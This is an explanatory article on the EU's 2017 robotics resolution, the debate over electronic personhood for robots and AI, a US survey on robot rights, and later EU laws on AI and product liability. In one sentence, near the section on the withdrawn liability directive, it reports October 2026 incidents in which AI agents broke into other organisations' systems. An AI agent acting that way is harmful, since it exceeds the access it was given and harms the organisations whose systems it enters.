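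*A Gradual Way Forward* (Cato Unbound, 2018) traces Delvaux's idea of an electronic person to two lawyers, Andrea Bertolini, who had worked on the RoboLaw project in Pisa, and Alain Bensoussan, from Paris. It bases this on conversations with Delvaux's assistant, Morgane Legrand, and the former MEP Eva Lichtenberger. Bertolini argues that robots are products and that nothing in their nature makes them persons, but that the law may still use personality as a tool where it serves a purpose, as it does with companies. Explaining the purpose to Leaders League, Delvaux said that the e-personality could raise a fund for victims where a robot's autonomy means that nobody can be held liable for an accident.

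A functional view of electronic personhood avoids the dispute about dignity and consciousness, but its defenders have to show that personhood works better as a legal tool than the alternatives. The Parliament's resolution makes this harder because it also listed a compensation fund, which would not require a new kind of legal person.

Bensoussan goes further and wants the law to recognise a "robot personality" now. He has suggested that it could even rest on natural law, a claim that *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?* reports with a question mark in brackets. That basis would make the status more than a convenient device, and the critics' worries about rights would be harder to dismiss. The Milan lawyer Stefania Lucchetti defended a more modest status. She told Delcker that holding the manufacturer or owner liable would no longer work once robots were fully autonomous,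 and that the EU should give them a personality "like companies have". This would not mean that a robot was conscious or could marry.

Some scholars have since worked out how such a limited status might operate. *Operational Agency* (2026) summarises one version, in which the AI is a legal person that must carry insurance for its victims, while its human creators are liable only for egregious conduct. A victim could claim on the policy up to its limit. But the manufacturer would not be liable for ordinary carelessness, which is close to what Sharkey feared. The incentive to fit the sensor would depend on how closely the insurer tied the premium to the robot's safety.

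### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved away from treating legal personality as a way to handle liability. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) separates fictional personhood, which companies have, from non-fictional personhood, which belongs to beings entitled to fundamental rights. It cites a 2021 survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for extending the fictional kind, and argues that a consensus is forming that the reasons for considering AI personhood at all are reasons for the non-fictional kind. If so, the debate has turned to the question Delvaux tried to keep out of it, whether a machine might deserve rights for its own sake.

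On liability, *From Slaves to Synths?* recommends first improving existing law through traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for possible harm. Corporate structures for AI systems could follow if necessary, provided any limit on liability is transparent and obeys the rules for other companies. Apart from the corporate structures, these recommendations are similar to the insurance, funds and "black box" recorders in the 2017 resolution.

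The best remaining argument for electronic personhood concerns machines without a clear owner. A delivery robot might keep running after its owner has gone out of business, or someone might set up a software agent to act on its own behalf. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to stop such systems from operating. Under this proposal, every obligation attaches to a legal person, and an agent without a clear owner cannot register. An agent that loses its owner also loses its authority when its credentials expire, and other systems then refuse to deal with it. This would make ownerless machines rarer, but it would not compensate anyone whom such a machine had already injured. The paper leaves open whether the law should instead recognise such an agent as a person. If the law did, the paper would attach obligations to the AI itself.

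### What the public thinks

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 online users in the United States about 11 rights that future robots or AI programs might have. Participants rated each right on a five-point scale, scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Participants then read one of four short sets of cards about legal personhood, for about a minute and a half on average, and rated the rights again.

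At first they opposed every right except protection from cruel treatment, which scored 0.17. An electronic person would need three of the rejected rights to pay for damage or make contracts.

| Right | Before the cards | After the cards |
|---|---|---|
| To hold assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |
| To enter contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| To sue and be sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Protection from cruel treatment | 0.17 | 0.21 |

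The cards reduced the opposition but did not reverse it for any right. Cards about non-human legal persons, such as companies and the Whanganui River, had the largest effect (standardised size 0.44). Cards about women, slaves and children, who have or had fewer rights than other humans, had the smallest (0.13). People seem to mind an electronic person less when they think of it as a sort of company, which is how Delvaux had been presenting it.

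The shifts may partly reflect participants guessing which answer the researchers hoped for, since every group read cards and none read arguments against robot rights. Lima and colleagues consider this unlikely because the shifts were consistently positive, but guessing could also have produced that pattern. The large difference in shifts between the sets of cards is better evidence that their content mattered. The researchers repeated the survey with 164 people chosen to represent the US population by gender, age and region. The ranking of the rights was similar, with a correlation of 0.86 before the cards and 0.66 after. Nobody in either sample lived in Europe, where the law would have applied.

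Lima and colleagues also write that the Parliament rephrased its proposal after a backlash from experts, replacing "specific rights and obligations" with "a specific legal status". The open letter cannot have caused this, because it appeared more than a year after the vote. The committee had removed the rights and obligations by January 2017, and "a specific legal status" was in Delvaux's draft from the beginning. If experts influenced the change, they must have been earlier critics, such as Schwarzkopf in June 2016 or Nevejans in her study that October. The timing alone does not show that either persuaded the committee.

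## What the resolution asked for and what the EU did

The European Commission never proposed the directive on robots that the Parliament had requested, but in 2024 the EU adopted two laws that address some of the same issues. The AI Act imposes heavier duties on AI systems that pose greater risks. The Commission, in *AI Act*, calls it the first legal framework for AI anywhere. The other law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, replaces the 1985 directive on defective products.

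| Request in the resolution | Nearest equivalent by December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter on robotics | Voluntary ethics guidelines of 2019; some duties in the AI Act | Partly |
| European agency for robotics and AI | AI Office inside the Commission | Partly |
| Register of advanced robots | Database of high-risk AI systems | Partly, once the high-risk rules apply |
| "Black box" recorder | Automatic logs in high-risk AI systems | Partly, once the high-risk rules apply |
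| Liability rules for robots | Revised product liability directive | Partly |
| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | Optional national compensation schemes | No |
| Study of electronic personhood | Expert report of 2019, which found it unnecessary | Largely |

These similarities do not show that Delvaux's report shaped the later laws, and in one case the work had begun before the vote.

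### The Commission's first answers

The Commission was already reviewing the 1985 directive when the Parliament debated the report. In that debate, Carlos Moedas said the complexity of digital technology made it particularly hard to determine who was liable when it failed. He also wanted more testing and experience before the EU designed a legal framework, and mentioned plans for cross-border routes where companies could test connected automated cars. The Commission later sent a formal reply to the resolution, and Parltrack lists the reply as SP(2017)310.

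The Commission set out its wider policy on 25 April 2018 in the communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. It promised ethics guidelines for AI and guidance on applying the 1985 directive to new technology, but proposed no legal status for robots. The open letter had appeared weeks before, though the timing alone does not show that it changed the Commission's plans.

The EU's focus was also shifting from robots to AI. Under the Parliament's definition, a smart robot needed "at least a minor physical support", which excluded programs without a body. The AI Act covers AI systems with or without a body, and the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Several of the 2017 requests therefore have equivalents that suit software better than delivery robots.

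### The charter on robotics

The European Parliament attached a charter to its resolution and asked the Commission to take the charter's principles into account when proposing laws on robotics. Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit had helped write the charter, which contains a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and separate model "licences" for designers and users.

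The engineers' code is voluntary. Under it, engineers should promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment, and their research should normally expose people to no more risk than ordinary life does. They should also make robots' actions reversible where possible, so that users can undo mistakes.

The Parliament wanted the code to treat "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being. Because nobody can convert these laws into machine code, the Parliament likewise regarded them as directed at designers, producers and operators. Treating humans as the responsible agents is somewhat at odds with the idea of an electronic person.

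Research ethics committees were to be independent, with members from several disciplines. They would monitor projects after approving them and could suspend or end research that became unethical.

The licence for designers calls on them to fit kill switches, make a robot's decision-making steps traceable, and ensure that people can identify a robot as a robot. Before testing a robot in a real environment, they should obtain a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. Users may not turn a robot into a weapon or collect personal information without explicit consent, and should respect other people's privacy, for example by switching off video monitors during intimate procedures.

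"Licence" is a misleading name because the charter provides for no body that could issue, refuse or withdraw one. One clause permits users to use a robot "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm", which sets no condition on them and is a promise only the manufacturer could keep.

In 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission published voluntary guidelines for trustworthy AI. Their four principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three closely resemble the charter's principles of autonomy, non-maleficence and justice. But those three, together with the charter's fourth principle, beneficence, have been standard in medical ethics for decades, so both sets of principles could come from that tradition.

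Parts of the designers' licence now have equivalents in binding law. Under the AI Act, providers must ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know they are doing so, unless it is obvious. Enforcement of the Act's transparency rules began on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to let a human interrupt the system, which resembles the kill switch, but the EU has postponed this and the other main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act has no equivalent of the licence's rule against turning a robot into a weapon.

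### An agency, a register and a black box

The Parliament asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI, with its own budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts. The agency would have advised public authorities, monitored robots across all sectors, recommended new rules and reported to the Parliament every year.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency, and its main enforcement powers concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It can do more there than the Parliament had suggested. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said that the Office has been able to demand information from companies and fine them since 2 August 2026. About three weeks after that date, the Commission asked several developers about their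 safety practices. Uuk added that Axel Voss, a German member of the European People's Party, was unhappy with the level of enforcement so far.

The register would have let authorities trace advanced robots in categories where registration was "relevant and necessary". The AI Act requires providers to enter many high-risk systems in an EU database. That database lists systems, not individual machines, and has no link to a compensation fund, so someone hit by a robot could not use it to look up that robot and find out who would pay.

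The Parliament asked for a black box in advanced robots and insisted that people must always be able to reduce an AI system's computations to an understandable form. The AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems automatically log events is more modest. It is also more realistic, since even a complete record of a neural network's computations may not explain why it made a decision.

### The expert report and the Parliament's second request

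The Parliament had left open whether liability should be strict or should follow a risk management approach. The Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose members were independent, and the group's 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, recommended a combination. It proposed strict liability for technology that operates in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. The operator, meaning whoever controls the risk of the operation and benefits from it, would be liable.

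A robot may have two operators, such as one company that decides where the delivery robot goes and another that continuously updates its software and provides essential support. The experts would make the company with more control over the risk liable. The injured pedestrian could then claim her full 100,000 euros without proving carelessness or a defect, though she might first have to find out which company had more control.

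The experts also compared robots with human helpers. If a company uses a robot for work that an employee would otherwise do, it should be liable for the robot as it would be for the employee. At first, courts would judge the robot by the standard they apply to humans. Once such machines outperform humans, courts would instead compare the robot with similar machines that the company could be expected to use. A pedestrian knocked down by a robot courier would then no longer be worse off than one knocked down by a human courier.

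Missing records would count against the defendant. If the delivery robot had not kept a required log of its route, or its operator refused to give the pedestrian reasonable access to the log, the court would presume whatever the log could have proved, unless the defendant disproved it. An operator who had to pay because of this presumption could recover the money from a producer who had failed to build in the recorder. The Parliament had attached no such legal consequence to the black box.

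The Parliament requested legislation a second time in October 2020, in a resolution drafted by Voss. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the resolution called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. This was firmer than the 2017 resolution and closer to Delvaux's first draft, although that draft had not limited strict liability to high-risk systems.

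### The liability directive that failed

The Commission chose a weaker approach. The AI liability directive it proposed on 28 September 2022 would have kept the requirement that someone be at fault, but made it easier for victims to prove their case. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that carelessness had caused the damage. For example, if the pedestrian showed that the delivery robot's operator had ignored reports of near misses, the operator might have had to prove that this had not caused the accident.

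The Parliament suspended work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In September 2024, a study requested by the legal affairs committee recommended replacing it with a software liability regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. That May, the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposed directive premature and unnecessary. The withdrawal became official on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The Commission said it would consider whether to make a new proposal or take another approach.

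The announcement came after the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal was already unlikely to be adopted.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, as IPWatchdog reported in *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her concern was valid, since each member state would have written the directive into its own law. But national rules on fault still differ without it, and the regulation recommended in 2024 would have addressed her concern better than withdrawing the directive did.

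The dispute returned to the Parliament in October 2026, after incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act is mainly about preventing harm, and any fine a company pays for breaking it does not go to the victim.

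### The product liability directive that passed

The revised product liability directive did pass, with the Parliament approving it in March 2024 and the Council in October, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. As first published, it covered only products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", wording that the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* repeats. The old directive covers only products placed on the market before that date, so a robot launched on 9 December itself would have come under neither. In May 2026 the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

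Software is now expressly a product, except for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it reaches the market. This addresses the Parliament's worry about robots that learn. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the cause is software that the manufacturer still controls, or the lack of a necessary safety update that it could still supply. Being able to send updates to the robot counts as control.

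The injured pedestrian must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she now gets more help. If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply, if the robot breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such accidents, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injuries, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

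If she succeeds, she collects 80,000 euros for her injuries. She also collects 20,000 for her equipment, unless she used it only for work, because the directive does not cover such property. If the robot's manufacturer and the maker of a faulty component are both liable, she can claim the whole sum from either. Neither a contract nor national law may limit what they owe her. For these claims, a member state therefore could not follow the suggestion in paragraph 59(c) to limit the liability of manufacturers that pay into a fund.

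She may still lose, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge available while the robot was within its control did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 2019 experts had opposed this defence for emerging digital technologies. It could protect the manufacturer in the case that worried the Parliament, a robot whose behaviour nobody could have foreseen, although member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions. The defence should rarely succeed when a robot merely learns a dangerous short cut, because the manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, not just that it didn't know about it.

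The directive does not make a company liable simply for operating a robot. If the robot was not defective and the operator was not careless, the pedestrian depends on national law and may receive no compensation.

The EU also did not create the compulsory insurance or the compensation fund that the Parliament wanted. Member states may use national schemes to compensate victims of defective products if nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without spending public money. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance, but the directive does not require anyone to buy it.

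### Official positions on legal personality

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) represents employers, workers and other groups and advises the EU institutions. Its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* opposed legal personality for robots. The committee adopted it on 31 May 2017, within four months of the vote. In a press release of the same title, the opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called for a "human-in-command approach" in which "machines remain machines".

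EESC (2019) repeated this position, warning that legal personality would undermine the preventive effect of liability law and create a moral hazard, an economics term for people taking greater risks when someone else bears the cost. Kate Darling had made much the same objection. City A.M.'s *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to society* reported that the committee feared the effect on "morality", apparently misunderstanding the term "moral hazard".

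The 2019 expert group on liability thought it unnecessary to give autonomous systems legal personality, because existing people or organisations could and should answer for the harm these systems cause. This was a practical judgement about liability and did not settle whether a machine could ever deserve rights. The report did not bind the Commission, but a group the Commission had set up had considered the option, which was most of what Parliament had requested in paragraph 59(f).

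The Parliament itself later adopted this view. In October 2020, less than four years after asking the Commission to study electronic persons, it stated in a resolution on liability that AI systems did not need legal personality. Its members argued about AI liability again in October 2026, this time over whether AI companies should pay for the harm their models cause.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* found in 2025 that AI systems were legal objects, not legal subjects, wherever the law had ruled on the matter. Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard, who wrote it, think courts may be able to manage today's liability cases by treating AI systems as objects. They expect harder cases once machines become more humanlike, for instance if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance.
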